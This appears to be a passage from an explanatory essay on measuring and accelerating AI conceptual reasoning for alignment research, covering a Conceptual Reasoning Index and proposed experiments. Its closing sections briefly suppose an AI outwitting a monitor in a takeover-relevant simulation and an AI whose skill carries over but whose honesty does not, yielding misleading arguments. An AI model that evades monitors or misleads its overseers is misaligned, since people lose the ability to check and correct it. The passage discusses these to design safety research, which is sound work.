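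More capable models were generally better at rating arguments, which supports the critics' view that conceptual skill comes with general capability. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, even though RLVR has made such reasoning very effective in mathematics. In 2025, that benefit apparently didn't carry over to judging arguments.

In August 2026 the team, now at Redwood Research, published a broader measure with Anthropic. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

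- A larger version of the argument test makes up 60% of the score. Epoch AI explains that it measures how closely a model's ratings correlate with the experts'. Experts don't fully agree with one another, so the highest realistic score is about 85.
- A consistency test makes up 20%. A model fails an item if, for example, it considers two things happening together more likely than one of them happening alone.
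- The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about an AI dealing with copies of itself.

The highest realistic score overall is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the top score of 73.6, and the best scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. If this trend continues, the argument test will start to saturate in about a year. So the critics may well be right that conceptual skill will improve without a special effort to accelerate it.

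However, the match with general capability isn't perfect. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this index. Some training choices evidently affect conceptual reasoning differently from other skills, so differential acceleration may be possible.

The index is a limited measure of what alignment research needs. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated almost all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with her. Cooper and colleagues also warned in 2025 that AI-written critiques in the dataset tended to be weak, so a model could do well partly by recognizing their style. Alignment research also requires noticing dangers that nobody has described, which is harder than judging somebody else's argument.

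### Experiments that could decide between the sides

In a more decisive experiment, a developer would train one copy of an AI on conceptual reasoning and give another copy the same amount of ordinary training. Evaluators would then compare the two copies' gains on new conceptual safety problems, general AI research, and strategic tasks that would matter in a takeover, such as outwitting a monitor in a simulation.

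Large gains on the safety problems with little change elsewhere would support differential acceleration. Similar gains on everything would support the critics, who say that examples of truly narrow improvement would change their minds. The toy model's 40% threshold is only illustrative, but it shows that the amount of spillover matters, as well as whether any occurs.

In existing transfer experiments, most of the benefit of training on logic puzzles stayed within logic, but training on conversation also improved mathematics. Neither experiment measured strategy, but if conceptual training transfers as conversation training did, it will also improve checkable skill, and the critics will be right to worry that it speeds up AI in general.

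Resolving the dispute over trust would take a different experiment. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training AI with varying amounts of supervision, on tasks of varying length, and measuring how well its alignment carries over to longer tasks that are harder to check. Evaluators could use problems they can check but pretend during training that they can't. If the AI kept using its full skill honestly on those problems, better conceptual skill would be very valuable. If its skill carried over but its honesty didn't, improving the skill further would only make its misleading arguments harder to catch.
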